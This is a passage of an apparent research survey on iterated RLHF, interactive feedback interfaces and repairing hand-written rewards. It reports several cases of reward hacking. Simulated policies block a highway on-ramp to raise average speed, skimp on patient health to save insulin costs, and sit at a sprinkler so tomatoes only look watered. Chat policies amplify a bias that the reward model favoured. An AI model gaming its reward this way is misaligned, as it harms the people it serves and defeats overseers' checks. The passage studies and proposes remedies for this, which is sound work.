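A reward model fitted to the first policy's responses learns mostly from mediocre ones, and the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes how its high scores diverge from human preferences. Comparing two weak answers provides little information about what separates a good answer from an excellent one.

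Crowdworkers preferred the policies trained in weekly rounds by a wide margin. More data alone could have produced this preference, so Bai and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with dataset size held fixed. The company's own reward models gave high scores to many more responses in the later comparisons, but this is weaker evidence because those models were trained on the same data.

Bai and colleagues also checked for overoptimisation without a gold reward. They split the comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained the policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. This check is easy to run, but if crowdworkers consistently overrate something, both halves will contain the error and both reward models will learn it.

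### Four rounds under controlled conditions

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment that Gao and colleagues had called for. They used small open models, with 410 million parameters for the policy and 70 or 160 million for the proxy reward models. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. In each of four rounds, they sampled responses to 1,000 instructions from the latest policy, had the gold model compare them, fitted a new reward model and trained the policy. They varied three choices and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

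| Choice in each round | Options | What worked |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the new reward model | Newest only, an equal-sized sample from all rounds, or everything so far | Everything so far |
| Reward signal | Newest reward model, an ensemble of all of them, or one model with averaged parameters | Little difference at 70 million parameters; ensembles gained most from larger models |
| Starting point for the policy | The original fine-tuned policy, the previous round's policy, or a blend | The original policy |

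After one round, the gold reward turned negative once the policy's divergence reached about 200. After four rounds, it was still positive at that distance, provided that each round had restarted from the original policy. It stayed positive even when the reward model saw only the newest 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in round one, so part of the benefit came from which responses were compared. Keeping all the earlier comparisons increased the benefit. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues had instead kept only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new labels would carry enough weight.

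The gap between keeping all the comparisons and keeping only the newest may be larger here than elsewhere. One round supplied 1,000 comparisons and four rounds supplied 4,000, while Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models needed about 2,000 before they learned much.

Policies trained onward from the previous round overoptimised in the second round, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. By then their responses were much less varied, which leaves a corrected reward model fewer kinds of response to reward. Restarting from the original policy avoids this but discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds.

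Gains shrank with each round and began to level off after the third. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round under every configuration. The proxy's scores also diverged from the gold model's in every round once the policy had moved far enough, even in rounds where the average scores looked close.

### Updating the reward model after every batch

Wolf and colleagues trained the policy for a long stretch between reward model updates, which gave it time to overoptimise. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind shortened the stretch, updating both a 9-billion-parameter policy and its reward model after every 64 comparisons. They always continued training from the latest version of the policy, the approach that had failed in Wolf's experiment.

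Earlier attempts to collect new comparisons during training tended to collapse after some number of batches. In the DeepMind method, a response's training signal is the predicted chance that it beats another response, minus one half. Adding a small positive constant to that signal, which the researchers call an affirmative nudge, prevented the collapse. They also went back to choosing queries by uncertainty, which they estimated with an ensemble of output layers on a shared reward model.

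With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the full method matched a policy trained on 200,000 in the usual single round. The researchers extrapolate that a million comparisons with the method would match a billion without it, though they tested nothing close to that scale. Another reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, both supplied the comparisons and judged the final policies, so the results couldn't reflect mistakes that human raters make consistently.

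It is unclear why uncertainty helped here and not on Atari. Asghari and colleagues changed several things at once, and their uncertainty estimate is more sophisticated than the spread of three separate predictions. They also used it to choose comparisons among several responses to the same prompt, while Christiano and colleagues compared clips from different moments of a game.

Other work in 2026 updates the reward during training without new human feedback. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) has the reward model sort the policy's latest responses into good and bad, drop the ambiguous ones and train on the rest. This may sharpen distinctions the reward model already makes, but it will also label as good any responses it confidently overrates. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a separate language model to describe any reward hacking it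 finds in the responses that training is reinforcing. A judge then checks new responses against those descriptions, and the policy loses reward for matches. *EvoRS* (2026) revises a system of judges and scoring rules as the policy changes. In its tests on writing and roleplay, the gains depended on continuing those revisions throughout training.

These methods save the cost of human labelling, and a language model might well detect a recurring pattern, such as a mention of goblins in every third answer. But people don't check whether the patterns it flags are faults, so the model's own biases become part of the reward.

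### When another round stops helping

Another round of comparisons helps most when the policy has started producing responses unlike any that people have compared, and least when the policy has a habit that appears in nearly all of its responses. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) demonstrates the second case with a bias that the original comparisons had favoured. Its researchers sampled four responses from their best policy for each of 2,560 new prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them, added the results to the old comparisons and retrained. In early rounds the share of biased responses climbed towards 100%. Later rounds suppressed the bias, but the policies then improved less in overall quality.

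The correction was slow because most new comparisons couldn't correct the bias directly. A reward model's score can be written as $q + bf$, where $f$ is 1 if the response has the biased feature and 0 if not, $b$ is how much the reward model overvalues that feature, and $q$ is everything else about the response. When both responses in a pair have the feature, $b$ cancels out of the difference, so the label gives no evidence that $b$ is too high. Once nearly all responses had the feature, most new pairs were of this kind. They diluted the older pairs that had taught the bias but didn't contradict them.

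*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) treats this as a general weakness of training in rounds, because the policy writes the responses that its next reward model will learn from, and so its habits shape the corrections it receives. The proposed remedy is to penalise the policy for responses that would strongly shift the reward model at the next retraining. A simpler precaution is to pair some of the new policy's responses with responses from an earlier policy that lacks the habit, so that raters can choose between responses with and without it.

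A developer can also test whether another round of comparisons is worth paying for by first having people label 500 pairs from the current policy. That is enough to estimate the reward model's accuracy on such pairs to within about 4 percentage points. If the model is much less accurate on these pairs than on the older comparisons, the policy is probably producing outputs unlike those the reward model learned from, and a full round should help. If the two accuracies are similar, more comparisons of the same kind are unlikely to add much. The reward model may now be right, or it may have already learned a mistake that the raters keep repeating.

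## Simulated robots: interactive displays for the people who give feedback

The people who compared clips in the robot and Atari experiments never saw the rest of the policy's behaviour and couldn't ask for a particular comparison. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a display that allows both. People can browse a whole batch of clips, pick two groups and compare them in a single judgement. With simulated users, this raised the true reward of the final policies by 69.34%. A test with ten people gave less certain results.

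### Browsing clips and comparing groups

The left half of the screen, the exploration view, shows every clip sampled from the current policy in a chart made of rings. Each segment of the innermost ring is one clip, and each segment further out is a cluster of the segments inside it. Clicking an outer segment selects all its clips.

A clip of a simulated robot is a series of joint angles and positions, often 20 or more numbers for each moment. To compare two clips, the researchers used dynamic time warping, which stretches and squeezes the two series to line them up before measuring the difference, so the same hop at two speeds counts as similar. Hierarchical clustering then starts with every clip on its own and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. The researchers also tried clustering the clips on flat scatterplots made with PCA and t-SNE, two common methods for drawing such data. A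 person gives one verdict on a whole cluster, so the clips in it should have similar true rewards. Over ten test cases, the hierarchical clusters varied significantly less in true reward than clusters found on either scatterplot.

The comparison view, on the right, plays the two selected groups as videos. The person can remove a clip that doesn't belong or move it to the other group, and then says which group is closer to the desired behaviour. In the exploration view, coloured lines join clips that the person has already compared, and grey lines mark suggested comparisons. The researchers left the reward model's scores off the chart to avoid biasing the labels. As a result, nobody can use the chart to spot a clip that the reward model scores too highly, whereas researchers could do this on Atari by plotting learned against true reward.

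### One judgement, many labels

The reward model still learns from pairs of clips, so a program converts each judgment between two groups into pairwise labels. For groups of $m$ and $n$ clips, it draws $\max(m,n)$ pairs, using every clip at least once. Each pair has one clip from each group, and the clip from the preferred group is labeled as better. Groups of 5 and 8 clips give 8 labels, while using every possible pair would give 40.

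*Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) describes a forerunner of the display that used every possible pair. A person circled clusters of still images on a t-SNE map and ranked the clusters. In two tasks, mostly with simulated people, the method reached the best result of ordinary comparisons in about 40% and 14% of the labelling time. But when Kompatscher and colleagues tried every pair, their policies often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

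A likely reason is that the 40 labels from one verdict all repeat a single opinion about two kinds of motion. Early in training, most clips show the robot falling over. If a person keeps marking standing as better than lying down, the robot learns to stand still. The reward model also needs less obvious comparisons, such as between crawling forward and lying still.

Mistakes multiply in the same way. If a person picks the wrong group of eight, the program writes eight wrong labels about similar clips, all in the same direction, which the reward model can't distinguish from a real preference. By contrast, the random labelling errors that did little harm in most Atari games were scattered. A group can also be mixed. If seven clips show a clean hop and one shows a fall, the program also labels the fall as better unless the person notices and removes it.

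Groups of clips can also make verdicts more reliable. If a person's impression of each clip is off by an independent random amount, the average impression of eight clips is off by only about a third as much. Averaging doesn't help if the person misreads every clip in the same way.

### Which groups to suggest

A batch of 200 clips contains 19,900 pairs and far more pairs of groups, so the program suggests where to look. It extends the rule that Christiano and colleagues used for pairs, which favoured clips on which three reward models disagreed. For two groups, the score is:

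$$s_g(g_1,g_2) = \frac{v_{\mathrm{inter}}}{r\,v_{\mathrm{intra}} + \epsilon}, \qquad r = \frac{\max(|g_1|,|g_2|)}{\min(|g_1|,|g_2|)}$$

Here $v_{\mathrm{inter}}$ is the variance among the three models' predictions, averaged over all pairs with one clip from each group, $v_{\mathrm{intra}}$ is the same average over pairs inside each group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $v_{\mathrm{inter}}$ is 0.09 and $v_{\mathrm{intra}}$ is 0.03, two groups of 6 score 3, while groups of 4 and 8 score 1.5. A high score means that the models disagree about how the groups compare but not about the clips within each group, so one verdict on the groups can apply to all their clips.

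A person who browses the batch may also find clips that expose a mistake all three models share. This rule, like the original one, tends to skip those clips.

### The test with simulated users

The 69.34% comes from a simulation with six tasks and five training runs for each method. Three tasks used walking or hopping robots, one used a robot arm, and the two simpler ones were crossing a grid and driving a car uphill. Each simulated user preferred the clip or group with the higher true reward, after some random noise was added. One user judged suggested pairs, one judged suggested groups, and one chose its own groups, spreading them evenly from bad behaviour to good.

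The last simulated user chose its groups by looking up each group's true average reward. Kompatscher and colleagues argue that a person exploring the clips could perceive these averages too. But a person would have only an impression of them, and a task that needs human feedback has no true reward to look up. The result is therefore better read as an upper estimate of what browsing could achieve.

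The researchers rescaled the rewards so that the middle half of all runs spanned 0 to 1. On that scale, suggested groups came out 41.3% above pairs, and self-chosen groups came out 28.04% above suggested groups and 69.34% above pairs. The first two figures add up to exactly the third, which wouldn't happen if they were ratios, so the 69.34% gain appears to be about 0.7 of that span rather than a 69% larger reward. In raw reward, the gain was large for the Walker robot (from 92 to 603) and the Hopper (from 1,221 to 2,053), and about 1% in the two simpler problems.

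Some of the gain came from having more labels. The simulated users supplied on average 400 labels by pairs, 690 by self-chosen groups and 1,209 by suggested groups. When the researchers gave every method the same number of labels, the rescaled rewards were 0.58 for pairs, 0.92 for self-chosen groups and about zero for suggested groups. Self-chosen groups were no longer significantly better than pairs, and suggested groups were significantly worse. Each label from a group comparison was therefore less useful than one from a pair unless the groups were chosen well.

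### The test with ten people

Ten people who worked with reinforcement learning taught the Hopper, a one-legged robot, to move to the right and keep its body high. Each gave feedback for 21 minutes with the display and 21 minutes with ordinary pairs, in varying order. The researchers told them to follow the suggested comparisons about two thirds of the time, so the results don't separate the benefit of browsing from the benefit of judging groups.

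Participants produced 86.7% more labels on average with the display than with pairs, and 10.8% of those labels contradicted the true reward, compared with 12.8% for pairs. For every 100 labels from pairs, the display therefore yielded about 187, with about 20 of them wrong, compared with 13 for pairs. The labels seem to have been counted after conversion. If so, and if the groups averaged four clips, participants would have made only about half as many decisions with the display as with pairs.

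The final policies earned an average true reward of 1,043 with the display and 648 with pairs. *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, a news item from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, reports this as a 60% improvement and mentions the small number of participants. The display led to the better policy for seven of the ten participants. If the two methods were equally good, the display would win for seven or more participants about one time in six, and Kompatscher and colleagues claim no statistical significance. Participants rated the display more useful and efficient but harder to use. The participant who trained the best policy found the display more mentally demanding than pairs.

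The researchers themselves also taught robots new tricks, including a double backflip from 1,032 labels in 34 minutes. Christiano and colleagues had needed 900 comparisons and just under an hour for a single backflip. Nobody taught the double backflip with ordinary pairwise comparisons as a baseline.

### Changing the reward's weights directly

An earlier display, from *Interactive Reward Tuning* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), lets people adjust the reward itself. The paper assumes that a designer can list what matters in a task but doesn't know how much each item should count. The reward is a weighted sum of the items, and the user has to find the weights.

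In the example, a user teaches the Walker robot to do the splits. The four items are the angle between the thighs, closeness to the ground, straight legs and a straight torso. Before the user starts, a single policy learns to act on any mixture of weights. The display then plots clips from many mixtures on a t-SNE map, which places similar motions close together. When the user selects an area of the map, the display shows the weights that produced those clips, along with sample videos and charts of the joint positions over time.

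In the example, the larger cluster contains robots that stay rigid and topple over, and its weights favour straight legs and torso. The other cluster contains real attempts at the splits. Some of these end with the torso on the ground or the legs bent. The charts show both faults, so the user filters out these attempts without watching every video. The final weights are 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2.

A person using this display can see why the reward favours a bad motion and correct the reward itself, which comparisons don't directly allow, however many are collected. The display works only because the reward has four readable parts, whereas a neural reward model for chat has billions of parameters and no comparable set of readable parts.

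The evaluation was entirely simulated, with no human participants or robots. Each trial scattered 200 random points on a plane and made one of them the hidden target. A simulated user repeatedly compared the average quality of two clusters and kept the better one. After 15 queries, this method scored 0.954, compared with 0.929 for pairwise comparison, where 1 means the target itself. Under another model of human error, the scores were 0.972 and 0.904. The simulation assumes that the map places similar behaviours together, which is the hard part on a real robot.

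### Rare failures inside a cluster

A user who compares clusters by their average can miss the best clip. Suppose one cluster has nine clips worth 0.4 and one worth 0.98, and every clip in another cluster is worth 0.6. The first cluster averages 0.46, so the user moves on to the second and never sees the 0.98 clip.

Both robot displays can hide failures in the same way, because they group clips by how the body moves and a fault may hardly change the movement. Clips of the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object would probably appear among clips of real grasps. Very rare faults may not be in the batch. If 1 clip in 200 exploits a loophole, 37% of batches of 200 contain no example.

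Clusters are more useful for a fault that has started to spread and looks different from good behaviour. If ten clips in a batch share an odd lunge that earns undeserved reward, they will probably form their own cluster. A person can then rank that cluster below a group of proper hops, which produces at least ten labels against the lunge. Someone who sees only one pair at a time can't target a fault this way.

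### Breaking answers into claims

For text, the hard part of giving feedback is reading. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built *DxHF*, an interface for comparing two answers from a language model. GPT-4 splits each sentence into short claims with one piece of information each. For example, a sentence about an actor who has also written and directed two short films becomes separate claims about acting, writing and directing. Another model estimates how relevant each claim is to the user's question, and the interface shows less relevant claims in paler grey. Lines labelled with a keyword connect similar claims in the two answers. People can hide all of this and read the original texts.

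The researchers tested DxHF on 160 crowdworkers, each of whom judged five pairs with it and five with plain text. The pairs came from Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworker comparisons, and a judgement counted as accurate if it matched the dataset's label. Accuracy was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% without. After the researchers excluded participants who were completely certain, the gain among the remaining 138 was 6.4 points. DxHF added 18 seconds to the average comparison.

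If errors are random, a label's value grows roughly with the square of its accuracy margin over 50%, so a margin of 16.3 points is worth about twice a margin of 11.6. The extra 18 seconds are therefore worthwhile whenever an ordinary comparison takes longer than 18 seconds, which is likely for answers of five sentences or more. This assumes that the recorded labels are right, but raters in that dataset often disagree.

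It is unclear which part of the interface helps. In a follow-up, 36 people made three comparisons with each of three versions. Accuracy was 66.7% (72 of 108 comparisons) with the full interface, 65.7% (71 of 108) without the lines and 63% (68 of 108) without the grey shading.

Shi and colleagues say DxHF doesn't suit judgements of tone, style or coherence. A reply consoling someone after a bad presentation, for example, would lose most of what made it good if a program cut it into claims. The user study left out pairs of answers that differed in length by more than 30 words, and questions that needed specialist knowledge. The shading could also bias raters, because a language model that consistently marks some kind of claim as irrelevant would steer them all the same way.

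*PrivacyAlign* (2026) guards against that kind of steering by having people compare two actions by an AI agent and commit to a judgement before they see an AI-written analysis. They may then revise their judgement. The same order would work in DxHF, but raters would first have to read both answers in full, which the interface is meant to spare them.

### What a display adds to a pair

*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) offers a conceptual scheme for comparing such tools, which it calls a reference model. In this scheme, a program samples behaviour, transforms it into something visible and puts it on an interactive display. A person then explores the display and gives feedback. The table sorts the interfaces by these stages, with the display and the exploring in one row.

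| Stage | Side-by-side pairs | Groupwise comparison | Interactive Reward Tuning | DxHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Two clips or answers | A batch of clips | Clips from many reward weights | Two answers |
| Transformation | None | Clusters of similar motion | Map of similar motion, charts of joints | Linked claims, shaded by relevance |
| Display and exploring | Watch or read | Browse, select and edit groups | Select areas, filter by measurement | Unfold, sort and highlight |
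| Feedback | One choice | One choice, converted to many labels | New reward weights | One choice |

Groupwise comparison lets people influence which behaviours they compare, while DxHF makes the difference between two given answers easier to see. A reward model trained on DxHF labels still receives ordinary preference data, with fewer errors if the tool works. The labels don't record what the rater noticed while comparing the answers. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) keeps some of that information by having people highlight the passages they like and dislike, and give reasons, before they rank two answers.

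Shi's scheme shows where an interface could help but not whether it does. The groupwise study trained policies on labels from real people, but only ten of them. The DxHF study collected labels but did not train a reward model on them.

### Groups of long answers

A person can watch eight robot videos at once and see within a second which robots fall over, but reading sixteen 200-word answers from a language model takes about 13 minutes at an ordinary pace. One judgement can also cover several clips of the same task, but not answers to different questions. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend fewer than 200 clips per round and doubt that their chart would scale to a language model's range of behaviour.

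Ranking is a more practical way to get several labels at once from text. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. These labels overlap heavily, as group labels do, so the developers processed all the pairs from one prompt together to limit overfitting. Unlike the group method, which labels pairs that nobody compared directly, a ranking orders every pair in it. A little evidence suggests that breaking rankings into pairs loses information. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), where a vision-language model ranked robot behaviour, training on whole rankings beat a Bradley-Terry variant, but the result was only just significant over five runs.

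Ranking text may not save time. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026, written in 2022) compared six ways of giving feedback. Half of the 360 participants judged summaries of news articles while a program adjusted the summariser to their taste, and they could stop once they were satisfied. Ranking several summaries took longer per round than choosing between two, took about as long per summary and didn't reduce the number of rounds. Participants using the ranking interface that allowed ties were happier with the final summary, at 74 points out of 100 against 64 for pairs. However, only 30 participants used each interface on text, and the program learned one person's taste rather than training a shared reward model.

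## Traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations: repairing a hand-written reward

Interactive Reward Tuning lets people correct a hand-written reward by changing the weights on its items, but this can't add an item the designer left out. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) proposes a remedy, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which keeps the hand-written reward and adds a correction learned from comparisons. In three of four simulations, PBRR needed clearly fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, and the two methods tied in the fourth. A program that knew the true reward supplied all the comparisons.

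### Four flawed rewards

Three of the simulations come from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which tested what happens when policies train on deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a policy controls a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers where an on-ramp joins a highway. The goal is short commutes, but the proxy reward is average speed. Policies with small neural networks merged their cars onto the highway, slowing the other cars slightly, while policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Stopping raised the average speed because most of the traffic is on the highway, but it left the people on the ramp stuck and made the average commute much longer.

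The fourth simulation is a toy problem in which an agent moves around a grid to water tomatoes. When the agent stands at the sprinkler, all the tomatoes look watered, and the proxy reward counts them as watered.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy reward | What the policy did | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Blocked the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a standard model of human driving |
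| Pandemic | No political cost for lockdowns | Kept strict lockdowns when infections were low | Imitates governments' COVID-19 measures |
| Insulin | Cost of treatment replaces health risk | Saved money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a conventional controller |
| Tomatoes | Tomatoes only look watered | Stayed at the sprinkler | Learned on a grid with fewer tomatoes |

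The experimenter chooses which reward counts as the true one. Pan and colleagues also used the insulin simulator the other way round, with health risk as the proxy and expected cost as the true reward, to represent a patient who can't afford the safest treatment. With insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, the treatment that lowered health risk more also cost more. The simulations can show whether a method moves a policy from one stated goal to another, but not which goal patients would choose.

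### The repair loop

The repaired reward for a step that takes the simulation from state $s$ to state $s'$ through action $a$ is:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\mathrm{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The correction $g$ is a neural network. Each round of PBRR has four steps:

1. Train a policy with PPO on the current reward, which in the first round is the proxy itself.
2. Run this policy and the reference policy $k$ times each.
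3. Collect a comparison for every pair that has one run from each policy, which gives $k^2$ comparisons.
4. Refit $g$ from scratch on all the comparisons so far.

The traffic and tomato simulations used $k = 19$, so 38 runs gave 361 comparisons per round. The insulin simulation used 1,521 comparisons per round and the pandemic simulation 6,241.

The reference policy matters because a policy that has found a loophole may use it in every run. If the cars block the ramp in both runs of a pair, the label gives no evidence about blocking, just as pairs of equally biased responses couldn't correct a chat model's bias. In PBRR, every pair includes a run from the reference policy, which doesn't use the loophole.

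*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) had already defined reward hacking relative to such a base policy. It requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. Average speed fits this definition because faster traffic means shorter commutes under ordinary driving, but the correlation breaks down when a policy blocks the ramp.

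Laidlaw and colleagues prevent hacking by strengthening the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy. Their penalty compares how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there, rather than the probabilities of actions, and they prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves under it. However, a strong penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy that may be mediocre, while a weak one lets it exploit the proxy. PBRR has no such penalty, so its policy can move far from the reference policy, although in the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations each round of training started from a copy of the reference policy.

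### Lowering one score without raising the other

PBRR fits the correction by minimising a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}^{+} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}^{-}$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}$ is the ordinary logistic loss on the comparisons. $\mathcal{L}^{+}$ applies to pairs the reward already ranks correctly and discourages any correction to them. $\mathcal{L}^{-}$ applies to pairs the reward ranks wrongly and discourages corrections to the preferred run, so lowering the rejected run's score fixes the ranking with the least penalty.

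Suppose, with invented numbers, that the proxy gives 10 to a run that blocks the ramp and 8 to a run where the reference policy merges clumsily. The merging run is labeled as the better one. The proxy would give 9 to a smoother merge that no policy has tried yet. The table compares two corrections.

| Behaviour | Proxy reward | Change both scores by 2 | Lower only the blocked run, by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
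| Blocking the ramp | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Clumsy merging (reference policy) | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Smooth merging (untried) | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Both corrections put clumsy merging 2 points above blocking, so the ordinary loss is the same for both, but they lead to different policies. If the correction changes both scores, clumsy merging has the highest reward, and the next policy copies the reference policy. If it lowers only the blocked run's score, smooth merging has the highest reward, so the next policy tries it, and the next batch of comparisons tests whether it is any good.

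Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that this can save many comparisons. They construct a problem with $n$ possible actions in which PBRR finds the best one after a single comparison, while comparing random pairs takes $n/2$ comparisons on average. The problem is designed to suit PBRR, since the best action has the second-highest proxy reward and ranks first once PBRR lowers the reward of the overrated action above it.

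PBRR can fail when the proxy underrates the best behaviour. Suppose a fourth way of driving is the best of all, but the proxy gives it only 7. Once smooth merging beats the reference policy's clumsy merging, the reward ranks every pair correctly and the loss discourages further changes. The policy then keeps merging smoothly and never tries the best option. PBRR therefore works best with an optimistic proxy, one that may overrate bad behaviour but doesn't underrate good behaviour.

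Strong evidence from the comparisons can still raise a score despite the penalties. Both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ equal 10 divided by the number of pairs that the reward ranks correctly, so they shrink as the repair proceeds.

### Results against other methods

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rescaled the true reward so that the reference policy scored 0 and a policy trained directly on the true reward scored 1. They compared PBRR with several alternatives:

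- Learning a reward from scratch. An ensemble of five reward models chose the pairs on which its members disagreed most, and the pool of candidate runs included some from the reference policy.
- Residual Reward Modeling (RRM), an earlier method that also adds a learned correction to an existing reward.
- Training on the unrepaired proxy with the penalty from Laidlaw and colleagues.
- Combining that penalty with either of the two methods that learn from comparisons.

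After two reward updates, PBRR performed much better than every alternative in the pandemic, insulin and tomato simulations. By the end of training, it matched or beat all of them in every environment, and its policies outperformed their reference policies.

Learning from scratch was unstable, and results rose and fell as comparisons were added. The tomato problem shows why. The comparisons favored runs that visited more tomato squares, so after 1,800 of them the learned reward was positive whenever the agent entered one. The agent stayed at a single tomato and collected this reward repeatedly, whereas the true reward counts only the first visit.

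RRM's poor results are more surprising, because it had worked well on robots. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) start from a prior reward, which can be written by a person or a language model or learned from demonstrations. They add a correction between −1 and 1, which they fit with the ordinary loss to comparisons between clips of the policy's own behaviour. In a simulated button-pressing task where 10% of the labels were wrong, the robot succeeded 98.8% of the time with a hand-written prior and 16.0% of the time without one. The method even worked with the prior's sign reversed. The correction network receives the prior's value as an input, so it could learn that low values were good.

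Cao and colleagues also tested RRM with people, which the PBRR study did not do with its method. Five volunteers made 400 comparisons for a window-opening task, and RRM again learned faster than the method without a prior. But the volunteers were shown each clip's cumulative reward as a reference, so their labels may partly reflect that number instead of their own judgement.

On the tomato grid, RRM's first policy went straight to the sprinkler and passed three tomatoes on the way. All the comparisons were between runs like this, and the runs that watered more of those three tomatoes were preferred. The correction therefore raised the reward along that path, and the agent never explored the top half of the grid. In Cao's robot tasks, by contrast, priors such as the distance from the gripper to the object mostly led the robot towards its goal, so its own clips showed useful progress. Hatgis-Kessell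 and colleagues also reimplemented RRM with a different training algorithm, PPO, which might have lowered its performance.

PBRR's advantage disappeared in the traffic simulation, where learning from scratch did as well after two updates. Learning from scratch with an extra incentive to explore matched PBRR after one batch. Perhaps one batch is enough in traffic for any method that sees both a blocked ramp and ordinary merging, and the candidate pool for learning from scratch included both kinds of run.

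The main results average only three random seeds, or independent repetitions of the whole procedure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added six more, but ran these for fewer rounds in every simulation except the tomato grid. With all nine, PBRR was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round in each simulation except traffic. This is a lenient standard, because a method could lead by chance in any of several rounds. Stronger evidence is that, in all four simulations, PBRR's typical result was at least as good as every alternative's in every round from the second onwards.

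The tuning was not entirely realistic. The researchers chose the form and strength of Laidlaw's penalty by looking at the true reward, and this favoured the methods that used the penalty. They also chose the size and learning rate of every reward network, including PBRR's, using comparisons that involved runs of a policy trained on the true reward, and a designer with a real problem would have no such policy.

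### Which parts of the method matter

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the loss and the choice of pairs separately. When they kept the comparisons with the reference policy but used only the ordinary loss, results were worse and less stable in all four simulations. On the tomato grid, the reference policy waters only three tomatoes. Its runs usually won the early comparisons, so the ordinary loss raised the reward for those three, and the new policy visited only those tomatoes.

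They also trained RRM with the three-term loss but did not change how it chooses pairs. RRM still needed more comparisons than PBRR in every environment except traffic. The two extra terms each made a difference only in the pandemic and insulin simulations. Removing $\mathcal{L}^{+}$ did more harm in the pandemic simulation, and removing $\mathcal{L}^{-}$ did more harm in the insulin one.

Other tests changed what the designer supplies:

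- A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as the default one. The researchers conclude that the reference policy needs to behave differently from the policy in training but doesn't need to be good.
- A proxy that penalised 3 of the 9 tomatoes, and so broke the assumption of optimism, still led to a nearly optimal policy, but only after more comparisons. The insulin proxy breaks the assumption too, since it marks down good but expensive treatment, and PBRR still did best there.
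- A proxy made from a random neural network defeated PBRR on the tomato grid. The method repairs a reward that contains some information about the goal, and without any, the researchers recommend learning from scratch.
- When half of each batch compared the policy's runs with one another, early results were worse in the tomato and pandemic simulations, but the pandemic policy eventually did better than with standard PBRR.

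The pandemic result suggests that comparisons with a reference policy are most useful early in training. Once the trained policy is much better than the reference, it wins almost every comparison, so the labels don't help it choose among its own good runs.

### What the theorems guarantee

One set of theorems bounds PBRR's cumulative regret, the total true reward lost over $T$ rounds because the compared policies were worse than the best possible one. This regret grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The proofs assume that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the total reward of a run is a weighted sum of features. One theorem covers simulations whose rules are given to the algorithm, and another covers simulations with unknown rules and finitely many states and actions.

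The bound applies to a version of PBRR that checks each pair of policies before comparing their runs. Both the current policy and the reference policy must still be candidates for the best policy, given the labels so far. The pair must also be informative enough that the algorithm's uncertainty about it, multiplied by a constant $C_1$, exceeds the uncertainty of the most uncertain pair of candidates. If the check fails, the algorithm compares that most uncertain pair instead. A larger $C_1$ lets the algorithm use the reference policy more often but loosens the bound in proportion. The proof needs $C_1 \geq 1$.

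In the four simulations, the researchers set $C_1$ to 0, which turns the check off, because with neural-network rewards they had no practical way to find all the candidate policies. The regret bound therefore doesn't cover the version they tested. They tested the bound separately on three tiny random problems with 729 possible policies each, using values of $C_1$ from 1 to 5. Over the second half of 50,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. For these tests they had to use a much narrower uncertainty range than the theorem prescribes, because with too wide a range the algorithm would never have ruled out any policy.

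A separate theorem does apply when $C_1$ is 0. If the policy stays the same after a refit, it earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. The argument has three steps:

1. The theorem assumes that each label depends on how far a run falls short of the best possible play. A policy that is optimal under the repaired reward never falls short by that reward's measure, so the repaired reward ranks none of its runs below any run of the reference policy.
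2. The theorem also assumes that the repaired reward agrees with every label. The labels therefore rank the runs in the same way.
3. Since the labels contain no errors, no run of the policy is truly worse than any run of the reference policy, and so the policy is at least as good on average.

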